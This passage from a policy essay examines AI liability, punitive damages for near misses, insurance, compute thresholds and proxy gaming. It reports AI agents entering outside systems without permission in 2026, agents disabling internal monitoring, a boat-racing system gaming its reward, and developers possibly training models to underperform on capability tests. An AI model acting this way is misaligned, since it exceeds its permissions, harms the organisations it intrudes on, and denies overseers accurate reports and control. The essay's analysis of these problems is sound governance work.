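- Administrative cost. Courts spend money only when something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to supervise careful and careless companies alike.

Shavell thought that the first and last conditions usually favour liability and that the other two favour regulation. He concluded that society should often use both.

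Developers know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. Liability's advantage in administrative cost is smaller than in most industries, because only a few companies train the most capable models and one agency could supervise them all. Developers also have a considerable chance of escaping suit. If someone used a model to help design a weapon, investigators might never find out, or might be unable to show that he would have failed without it. The largest obstacle is that developers may be unable to pay for the harm.

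### A company that cannot pay

Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution that costs $0.5 billion a year would cut the chance to 0.1%. It would reduce expected harm by $0.9 billion a year (0.9% of $100 billion), which is more than it costs, so the developer should take it.

If the developer can lose only $20 billion before it is bankrupt, the precaution saves it just 0.9% of $20 billion, or $0.18 billion. It therefore declines to spend the $0.5 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning that it is unable to pay for the harm it causes. A 50% chance of escaping suit halves the saving again:

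| What the precaution saves the developer each year | Victims always sue successfully | Victims sue successfully half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Developer can pay $100 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.45 billion |
| Developer can lose only $20 billion | $0.18 billion | $0.09 billion |

The developer takes the precaution only in the top left case. Under Becker's formula, a court could remedy the top right case by doubling the damages to $200 billion, if the developer had that much. Doubling the damages does nothing in the bottom row, where the developer has already lost everything.

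If harm is certain to lead to a lawsuit, a developer needs at least $56 billion at stake before the precaution is worth its cost. The largest technology companies have that much, so they are not judgment-proof in this case. But a start-up would be, and a large company might put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

If a harm leaves nobody alive to punish it, no penalty can follow. The probability of a sanction is zero, so multiplying the penalty doesn't raise its expected value. The people who run the company would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but they have that reason regardless of the law. They may also believe that a competitor will take the same risk if they don't.

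Even a developer with unlimited money has to estimate the risk. If its managers believe that the precaution cuts the annual chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.01%, they value it at only $0.09 billion and decline it. A court doesn't have to measure a system's safety in advance, but the company does, and it faces much the same obstacles to measurement. Liability gives the company a reason to look for better estimates, but it leaves the decision with the people who gain most from an optimistic estimate.

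### Punishing near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil starts from the same difficulty, arguing that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. He therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) in smaller cases that could have turned out much worse, so that defendants pay for the risk of those disasters before they happen.

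The previous example, with some more invented figures, shows how this would work. Suppose the same weakness that could cause the $100 billion harm also causes small incidents that cost $50 million each. These happen in 10% of years without the precaution and 1% of years with it. If a catastrophe occurred, the developer could pay $20 billion, leaving $80 billion that no court could collect. A 1% annual chance of an uncollectable $80 billion averages $0.8 billion a year. A court can collect the same average amount by awarding $8 billion in punitive damages for each small incident, because these incidents happen in 10% of years without the precaution.

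The precaution makes those incidents nine percentage points less likely, so it now saves the developer another 9% of $8 billion, or $0.72 billion. Adding the earlier $0.18 billion brings the total saving to $0.9 billion, the same as under full liability. The developer therefore takes the precaution, even though it could never have paid for the catastrophe.

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies two obstacles in current American law: it requires victims to prove negligence, and it greatly limits punitive damages. He would remove the first by making developers strictly liable, so that they pay for harm even if they took reasonable precautions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which the law already treats this way.

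The second obstacle is partly constitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be lawful. The award in the example is 160 times the compensation. However, in *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), the Court had upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage than it did. That reasoning fits a near miss well, but nobody knows whether the Court would extend it to a catastrophe that has never happened.

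More basically, the court has to know how likely the catastrophe was. If it put the annual chance at 0.1% instead of 1%, it would award $0.8 billion and the developer would again decline the precaution. The proposal thus requires the measurement that liability was supposed to make unnecessary. Its supporters can fairly reply that a rough estimate is better than treating the risk as zero, as ordinary damages do. A court would also have a real incident to examine, which an inspector does not have before release. Weil has written a separate post on how technical AI safety researchers could help implement such damages.

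Developers might also find ways to prevent small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledged this problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and answered that courts should award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. If a simple filter would have stopped the small incidents without reducing the catastrophic risk, the court would award no punitive damages. The developer would then gain little from installing the filter for show. But it would also have no new reason to take the $0.5 billion precaution, at least until it had installed the filter and incidents continued.

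The proposal is least useful against dangers that come without warning. Weil concedes that it can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. If a model behaved well until it caused a disaster, a court would never have the chance to award these damages.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law, the law of civil claims for harm, mainly as a "gap-filler" until there is meaningful regulation. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost. He is right about ordinary accidents, and his near-miss damages would extend that advantage to some catastrophes. For sudden catastrophes, though, damages cannot match the advantage of a regulator that can intervene before release.

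### Making developers buy insurance

According to Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover required as a model's potentially dangerous capabilities grow. Developers would then pay a premium every year instead of only facing a penalty that might come in ten years. If the developer in the example had to insure against the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year without the precaution and $0.1 billion with it, so the precaution would again save $0.9 billion.

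The insurer lowers the premium only if it can see that the precaution works. If it charges every developer the same premium, the precaution won't lower that premium, and compulsory insurance could make the developer less careful than when its own $20 billion was at stake.

Insurers have sometimes become effective safety inspectors. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured. Its engineers could test a boiler's strength, and boilers exploded often enough for the company to learn which faults were dangerous. Insurers have no such record for AI catastrophes, so they would base premiums on the same expert guesses a regulator would use. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies.

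The insurance industry's resources are also limited. American law has required nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance since 1957. Each site needs $500 million of private cover, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a common fund. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion, and Congress has limited the operators' liability to roughly that sum. A similar scheme for AI would cover a serious accident, but only about a sixth of the harm in the example. It could still be useful, because developers who had to pay for each other's accidents would have a reason to monitor each other.

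### Penalties that a company deserves

All these calculations assume that penalties are meant to deter, so a fine that changes nobody's behaviour is a waste. If a penalty is justified because the offender deserves it, as the reformers of American sentencing argued in the 1970s, it doesn't have to change anyone's behaviour, but then a legislature can't count it as protection against catastrophe.

The penalty that best deters harm can differ from the penalty an offender deserves. Becker's formula sets a larger fine when an offence is harder to detect, but an offender who is harder to catch only by luck is no more to blame. Strict liability can deter a careful company whose system harms someone, but it is hard to say the company deserves punishment. It can still owe the victim compensation, because the victim's claim doesn't depend on blame.

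The $8 billion award in the near-miss example would look grossly excessive to someone who based punishment on the $50 million of harm done. It would be easier to defend as deserved if the developer's managers had known they were risking a catastrophe and released the system anyway, because people can be to blame for the risks they take as well as the harm they cause.

### Liability law for AI

The European Union has made it easier to sue over defective software. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including AI systems, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it does not. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively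 difficult and the injured person shows that the defect or link is likely.

These rules reduce the chance of escaping a lawsuit, but only for some kinds of harm. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of data they don't use professionally. A company could not claim under the Directive if an AI agent entered its servers. Manufacturers generally have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This may help AI developers, because some failures of their models are very hard to find. The Directive also does not require developers to buy insurance, so some may still be unable to pay the damages they owe.

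A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Businesses harmed by AI, and anyone whose loss is purely financial, therefore still depend mostly on contracts and each country's rules.

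American law on AI liability comes mainly from the states' ordinary rules on negligence and defective products. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, but the claimant must still prove the rest of the case.

Legislators have proposed larger changes, some expanding developers' liability and others limiting it. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025 by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue their developers. A Rhode Island bill from the same year would make developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the system, if a human who behaved the same way would have been at fault. Senator Cynthia Lummis's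 RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals, such as doctors, use their products, provided the developers publish specified technical information. This would replace some penalties after harm with a disclosure requirement.

### What followed the intrusions of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents entered the systems of outside organisations without permission. These incidents are a useful test of liability because the victims and the developer were identifiable, and the harm was much less than a catastrophe would cause.

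The best-known victim was the AI company Hugging Face, in July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over that and other incidents on 16 November, and no court has yet ruled on the case. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found.

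Bonta seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000. A court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of people a false statement misled, but it would have to find 200,000 violations for the penalties to reach $0.5 billion, the cost of the precaution in the example.

The other remedies could matter more. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says that Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Although the lawsuit is over past events, an order to change practices would govern future conduct. The judge would have to decide which safeguards are good enough, which regulators already struggle to do.

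The case also shows how penalties can discourage openness. The Associated Press notes that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. A company that expects its disclosures to appear in a complaint has a reason to make fewer of them. Arlen warned of a similar effect, that companies might avoid investigating their own staff. A court could reduce this effect by giving credit for prompt reports and treating concealment more harshly than the incident.

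The Australian case has led to new proposals but no prosecution. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. OpenAI says it learned of this in August, and the government found out in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). In October, senior OpenAI executive Jason Kwon apologised to members of the Australian parliament, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

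The Australian Federal Police later said that it had received no formal report and had not opened a criminal investigation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* adds that Albanese gave no direct answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. Crimes of unauthorised access usually require someone to intend the access, and proving that anyone at a company intended what its agent did is hard.

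The direct harm was also small. Albanese called it minor, and OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Ordinary damages would therefore be small and do little to deter a more serious intrusion. Weil designed his punitive damages for this kind of case, but a court would first have to decide how likely the same weakness was to cause a catastrophe, and nobody has published a credible estimate of that likelihood.

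On 10 November, Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. Information Age describes one possible reform, a "failure to prevent" offence similar to Britain's for bribery. A developer would commit the offence by not taking reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm, and prosecutors would not need to prove intent. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027.

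The review also recommended that AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents to the government. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone. While that choice is theirs, a developer can greatly improve its chance of avoiding a lawsuit by staying silent, because a victim who never learns of an intrusion can't sue over it. A legislature that wants to rely on penalties after harm therefore first needs a compliance rule that requires developers to report breaches.

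## Why do proxies stop tracking safety, and what slows the drift?

A duty to report breaches helps a regulator only while the number of reports rises and falls with the number of breaches. Most proxies start with some connection like this and can lose it in two ways. People may change their behaviour to satisfy the proxy without serving its purpose, or technology may change until an old definition covers the wrong things. A remedy for one may not help with the other.

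### Misspecified rules

The term "misspecification" comes from engineers who train AI systems. *The governance misspecification problem* gives an example from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI wanted a system to win a boat race in the video game CoastRunners. They rewarded it for points, which was easier to program than rewarding it for its place in the race. The system learned to drive in circles and collect the same bonuses repeatedly, because this scored more points than finishing. It crashed into other boats and occasionally caught fire while doing so.

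Engineers call the real goal (winning) the ideal specification and the goal they programmed (points) the design specification. The revealed specification is whatever goal best describes what the finished system does. The article applies these terms to law. The legislature's purpose is the ideal specification, the text it enacts is the design specification, and the effects of enforcing that text are the revealed specification. A law is misspecified when those effects do not serve the legislature's purpose.

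Some rules are misspecified from the start. In 2011 Nevada defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal the law and write another. Other rules fail later. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty prohibited placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union developed missiles that left their orbital path before completing a circuit, so they were never legally "in orbit". The US Congress wrote the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 expecting people to copy music on digital tape recorders, and the Act's definitions excluded computer hard drives. A court later held that the Act did not cover an early MP3 player.

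Careful drafting would have prevented Nevada's mistake, but it protects much less against an opponent who studies the finished text or an invention nobody has thought of yet.

Technology can also bring a proxy closer to its purpose. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, warned of a "regulatory mismatch" in proposals to prevent bioweapons by regulating language models. They found that Wikipedia contained much the same pointers on starting a pandemic as language models had given in a widely reported 2023 study. By 2025, several developers could no longer rule out that their models would help novices build such weapons, so a rule aimed at language models matched the danger better than it had two years earlier.

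### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was writing about British monetary policy. Officials had hoped to control the money supply through its past relationship with interest rates, but the relationship broke down when they relied on it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

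Police statistics in England and Wales are a well-documented case. In the 2000s, the government set police forces targets for reducing crime and solving cases. Preventing burglaries would help a force meet such a target, but so would leaving some burglaries unrecorded or classifying them as less serious crimes.

The country also has a crime survey, which asks a large sample of residents about crimes they have experienced, including those they didn't report to the police. For comparable offences, the Office for National Statistics found that crime recorded by the police fell by 33% between 2006/07 and 2011/12, while crime measured by the survey fell by 17%. Crime was falling, but the police figures made the fall look about twice as large.

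In 2014 the police inspectorate compared the crimes victims had reported with those forces had recorded, and estimated that forces had failed to record 19%, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 26% for sexual offences and 33% for violence. A parliamentary committee had already blamed under-recording on a culture of targets, which survived in many forces after the government abolished national targets in 2010. The inspectorate also found that many officers did not know the recording rules and that supervision was poor, so targets explain only part of the gap.

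Researchers noticed the problem because they had a second measure, a survey, that the police did not control. AI regulators would find it hard to run a similar survey, because an organisation may not know that an AI agent has entered its systems.

Strathern's version of the law is too strong, since a target can distort a measure and still do more good than harm. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, mentions a company that switched from paying its workers a fixed wage to paying them for each car windshield they installed. Output rose, partly because the job was narrow and easy to monitor. By contrast, when Sears paid its mechanics based on repair profits, the mechanics persuaded customers to buy unnecessary repairs.

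### How a stricter rule can do harm

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, analysed how useful a flawed measure can be. Gibbons gives a simpler version of the model in which everyone is risk-neutral.

Suppose an AI developer divides its effort, *a* = (*a*₁, *a*₂), between paperwork (*a*₁) and safety work that a regulator cannot see (*a*₂). This effort costs the developer |*a*|²/2 = (*a*₁² + *a*₂²)/2, so each extra unit of a task costs more than the last. The true value of the effort is *f*·*a* = *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂, where *f* gives the value of one unit of each task. The regulator sees only a score, *g*·*a*, where *g* gives the points earned by one unit of each task. The regulator rewards the developer with *b* per point, which under a law could be a reduction in the developer's expected penalty.

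The developer maximises its reward minus its cost, *b*(*g*·*a*) − |*a*|²/2, so it chooses *a* = *bg*. It divides its effort according to what earns points, whatever the size of the reward. The net gain to society, value minus cost, is then *b*(*f*·*g*) − *b*²|*g*|²/2, which is largest when *b* = *f*·*g*/|*g*|².

Even with the best *b*, the regulator achieves only a fraction cos²θ of the ideal gain, where θ is the angle between *f* and *g*. If the score weights tasks in proportion to their value, θ is zero and the regulator achieves the full gain. At 90 degrees the score is useless, and beyond that any reward for a higher score does harm.

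Suppose, with invented numbers, that *f* = (1, 3) and *g* = (2, 1), so unseen safety work is three times as valuable as paperwork but earns half as many points.

| Reward per point | Paperwork | Unseen safety work | Value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| *b* = 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| *b* = 3 | 6 | 3 | 15 | 22.5 | −7.5 |
| Ideal effort | 1 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

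The angle here is 45 degrees, so the best reward achieves half the ideal gain. Doubling that reward eliminates the gain, and tripling it leaves society worse off than having no rule.

At *b* = 3 the developer does the ideal amount of safety work but six times the ideal amount of paperwork, which causes the loss. In this version of the model, harsher enforcement wastes money but does not make anyone less safe. A legislator who cared only about preventing a catastrophe might accept the waste.

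The example also assumes that every extra page of paperwork benefits the developer. Under a rule with a pass mark, a developer that has filed a complete form on time gains nothing by filing a longer one, which limits both the waste and the incentive to do better. Paperwork is more likely to keep growing under a vague duty, where each extra document might help in court. Banks that file millions of suspicious activity reports to avoid fines are in roughly that position.

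Nobody can calculate θ for a real AI law, because that requires knowing the value of the unseen safety work. But the model still shows that a regulator choosing a proxy should consider what a company would do to raise its score. Choosing a score just because it has gone along with safety in the past is a common mistake. Gibbons explains that two measures can be highly correlated because the same outside events affect both, as when a recession lowers both a company's earnings and its share price. Paying managers for short-term earnings may still lead them to neglect the company's future. Similarly, careful AI developers may happen to write long safety frameworks, but forcing a careless developer to write one would not make it careful.

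### Rewarding one task at the expense of another

In the simple model, extra paperwork does not make safety work any harder. Gibbons notes that this assumption rules out cases where tasks compete for a person's attention. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies those cases.

Supporters of paying teachers according to their students' test scores expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking, and students' speech and writing. If a teacher has limited attention, a bigger reward for test scores draws it away from everything the tests leave out.

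Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best reward for the measurable part of a job can be zero. In their example, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether he finishes on time, but not how careful or courteous he is. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and will divide it as the homeowner asks. The job is worthless if he takes no care. A bonus for finishing on time would make him put all his effort into speed, so the homeowner does best to offer no bonus.

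The result depends on the contractor doing some careful work without being paid extra for it. Otherwise, paying for speed would not draw him away from any careful work. Likewise, a law that rewards documentation can draw a developer's staff away from looking for dangers only if they already do so on their own initiative. Suppose a safety team spends 60 hours a week looking for unknown dangers and 40 on documents. If a new penalty for incomplete documents changes this to 20 and 80, the company's records will improve while its models become more dangerous.

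This is a reason to be cautious about penalties on paperwork, but it doesn't show that AI laws have had this effect. If SB 53's paperwork takes about as long as Rinehart roughly estimated for an early version of New York's bill, a large developer's safety staff would spend only a small part of their time on it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the work that is easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. An AI developer could have one team write its reports and leave another free to look for dangers. This would protect the second team's time, but the two teams would still compete for funding.

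*Misaligned Agents* (2026) proposes choosing managers who favour the work that is hard to measure. The paper is about human managers, whom strong incentives push towards whatever their employer measures well. A manager who cares about the hard-to-measure work partly corrects for that push, while raising the reward for that work would only encourage more gaming. A company can use this idea when it hires a head of safety. The idea is less useful to a legislature, which can require a company to fill the post but can't require it to choose someone who cares about safety.

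### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

A proxy can also fail without anyone trying to get around it. In the early 1990s, the US government restricted exports of supercomputers to keep them from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), exporters needed a licence for any machine above the initial limit of 195 MTOPS.

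Ordinary computers soon caught up with the limit. The government raised it to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994 and, for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, to 7,000 in 1996. It reached 28,000 in August 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later. Over the decade, the limit doubled about once a year. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have counted as restricted supercomputers in 1996.

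The rule was also under-inclusive, because buyers could link many permitted machines into a cluster. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2000) that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit was 28,000. One cluster that GAO pictured was in India, which was subject to the restrictions. Government and industry experts told GAO that MTOPS was an "outdated and invalid" way to decide which computers needed a licence.

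The importance of clusters was disputed. Experts at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters did not match a single powerful machine. The limits may therefore have kept slowing some military work after they stopped controlling total computing power.

A 1995 study for the Departments of Commerce and Defense called MTOPS a poor basis for export controls. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he wanted to end the controls because no meaningful standard was available, but a 1998 defense law required him to keep them. The House of Representatives voted against repealing those requirements in 2003. The government replaced MTOPS with a different measure of speed in 2006.

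### Are training-compute thresholds going the same way?

The compute thresholds in AI laws also count operations, but they count the total used to train a model rather than how many a machine can perform per second. *The governance misspecification problem* predicts that they will fail for similar reasons, because computing gets cheaper and better methods need less of it. The cost of training a simple system to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

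Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation a language model needs to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, developers need about 27 months to match the performance of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations while using only 10²⁵. Their range of 5 to 14 months per halving means this tenfold reduction could take anywhere from about a year and a half to four years.

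Published details of models with open weights show the effect. The rough estimates below assume six operations per parameter per token. The three later models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the table counts only the parameters used.

| Model | Released | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
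| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 32 billion | about 30 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 7 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Llama 3.1 on most of its benchmarks, and the two models from 2026 are considerably stronger than both. Yet on these figures, only Llama 3.1, the weakest of the four, is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The estimates leave out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, and including it could bring the total for some newer models closer to the threshold.

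The best models from American companies are harder to compare with a threshold on training computation, because their developers do not publish how much they used. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. Developers have also improved results by using more computation for each answer, which a training threshold does not count.

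There is also evidence that the decay is slower than these figures suggest. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in late 2025 that many measured efficiency gains came from methods that help mainly at large scale. If so, small developers are catching up more slowly than the average implies. The companies with the most capable models also still tend to use the most computation, so a computation threshold remains a reasonable way to find most important developers, even if it misses some important models.

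*The governance misspecification problem* predicts that compute thresholds will also become over-inclusive. In 2025 Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. But covering more models does not necessarily make a threshold over-inclusive. Restricting a desktop computer in 2004 was pointless because China could buy a similar one elsewhere, but a model that can help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous when fifty companies have one. Under-inclusion is therefore probably the more serious error for AI, and raising the threshold, as the government did with MTOPS, would make it worse.

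The American threshold has so far stayed the same. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set it at 10²⁶ operations for general models. President Trump later revoked the order, but California and New York then adopted the same figure in laws they enacted in 2025 and 2026.

### Purpose clauses and scheduled reviews

A legislature can write a rule's purpose into its text and tell courts to interpret the rule accordingly. *The governance misspecification problem* recommends this for compute thresholds, but acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on whether such clauses work. They are most useful for ambiguous words. For example, knowing that a threshold is meant to catch dangerous models will help a court decide whether some stage of training counts towards it. But if a rule applies only above 10²⁶ operations, a purpose clause cannot extend it to a model trained with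 9 × 10²⁵. In the MP3 player case, the court recognised that its reading would "effectively eviscerate" the Audio Home Recording Act, but still followed Congress's definitions.

A clear purpose may help officials more than courts, by reminding officials that the number is only a proxy. Reviewers can also compare the results with that purpose.

The 1998 law required a demanding review of changes to the supercomputer limit. Whenever the President changed it, he had to send Congress a report covering whether similar computers were available from other countries, all their potential military uses, and the effect on national security. GAO found the reports for 2000 inadequate, and its *Export Controls* (2001) reached the same conclusion about the next change. GAO found the requirements still unmet in 2002, as did *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).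 The administration kept filing reports without doing the required analysis, much as a company might have a safety framework that nobody uses.

GAO's independent audits exposed this failure but could not correct it. A review is more likely to matter if neglecting it has consequences, for example if the old limit stays in force until an outside body accepts the officials' analysis. Such a rule would delay good changes as well as bad ones. California's yearly reviews of SB 53's definitions can only produce recommendations to the legislature for changes.

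### Updating quickly

Regulators need to update a proxy quickly if it goes out of date quickly. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a threshold that was right a year ago is now almost three times as high as it should be. To change a rule, US federal agencies normally have to publish a draft, consider comments and wait 30 days before the final version takes effect, although they can sometimes skip these steps.

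Export controls on AI chips show what quick updating can achieve. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions, the A800 and H800, to Chinese customers. In October 2023 the department banned those too, under a rule that took effect in less than a week. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that if companies redesigned a chip around a limit, she would control it "the very next day".

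The department took a year to update its limits, and in that time Chinese companies could buy the modified chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, for the 2023 limits, and the government did not require a licence for it until April 2025. An agency that updates a number after each redesign stays behind, because the company can start its next design as soon as it reads the new rule.

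Frequent changes also give companies more chances to influence the limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) traced the limit's increase to 190,000 MTOPS back to a letter from an industry coalition. Companies had told officials that machines of that speed would become widely available in early 2002, and the President's report named ten manufacturers. When GAO contacted them, only one was making such a machine, and some of the others had no plans to. Commerce officials had not formally studied foreign availability because, they said, industry had already made its case informally.

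A legislature could avoid constantly updating the threshold by defining it relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that only about 14 to 16 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest, a much steadier number than under a fixed threshold. But the law would stop covering a model that was dangerous in 2026 as others grew larger, though the model would be no less dangerous. A company might also need to know how much computation its competitors had used to tell whether the law covered it.

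### Random checks

Random checks discourage gaming because a company that does not know which claims an official will examine has to be careful with all of them. Suppose a tenth of a developer's safety claims are false. An official who checks 5 claims at random has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of finding at least one false claim, and checking 20 raises the chance to 88%. In Gujarat, random repeat measurements were one of the changes that together reduced false pollution reports.

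Regular outside audits also seem to have improved the English and Welsh police records. The inspectorate kept checking forces after 2014, and its estimate of the share of reported crimes that forces recorded rose from about 80% to about 92%. Other changes, including the retreat from targets, probably contributed. Recorded violence then rose sharply, while the crime survey showed no similar rise. An AI regulator that starts checking incident reports should likewise expect reported incidents to rise as companies report more honestly.

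Random checks are much less useful for work that an official could not assess even after inspecting it, such as a search for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. They also don't fix a threshold that new technology has made outdated, since every company may be reporting its training compute truthfully.

### Using several proxies

Adding a second proxy can help a great deal if it errs in a different direction from the first. In the worked example, the score *g* = (2, 1) overweighted paperwork. Suppose the regulator also confidentially surveys the developer's engineers, who give higher marks when the company does more safety work and lower marks when paperwork takes up their time. Let this second score be *h* = (−1, 2).

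The survey alone also achieves only half of the ideal gain. But the two scores add up to (1, 3), which equals *f*. If the regulator rewards both at one unit per point, the developer does 1 unit of paperwork and 3 of safety work, which achieves the whole ideal gain of 5.

This example uses numbers chosen to give a perfect result. With real scores, the regulator would not know the right weights, and employees might inflate their answers to protect the company. A second score based on documents would add little, because it would give too much weight to the same kind of work. Safety work also comes in far more than two kinds, and no combination of scores will reward a kind that affects none of them.

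Adding a second criterion to a threshold can make a law narrower or wider, depending on how the law combines them. SB 53's revenue criterion makes the law narrower because a developer must exceed both the revenue and compute thresholds. A law would be wider if it covered any model that exceeded either a compute threshold or a set score on tests of dangerous capabilities. It could cover an efficient model like those in the table, but it would also cover more harmless ones. A developer could still train its model to do badly on the capability tests, so officials would need to run some tests themselves and change them often.

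## When is a proxy worth enforcing, and when should permission be refused instead?

Improving a proxy is worthwhile only if enforcing one is the right choice. A legislature could instead forbid a developer from proceeding until it shows that its system is safe, wait until researchers understand the danger better, or fund research that would make safety measurable. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI argued that, beyond some level of capability, developers should have to show that their safeguards are good enough before they continue.

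### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a model passes 300 realistic tests without a failure. By the rule of three, its true failure rate could be anything from zero to 1%. If a regulator has to show that the rate is above 0.1% to stop the release, the release goes ahead, because the regulator has no failures to cite. If the developer has to show that the rate is below 0.1%, the release must wait until the model has passed about 3,000 tests.

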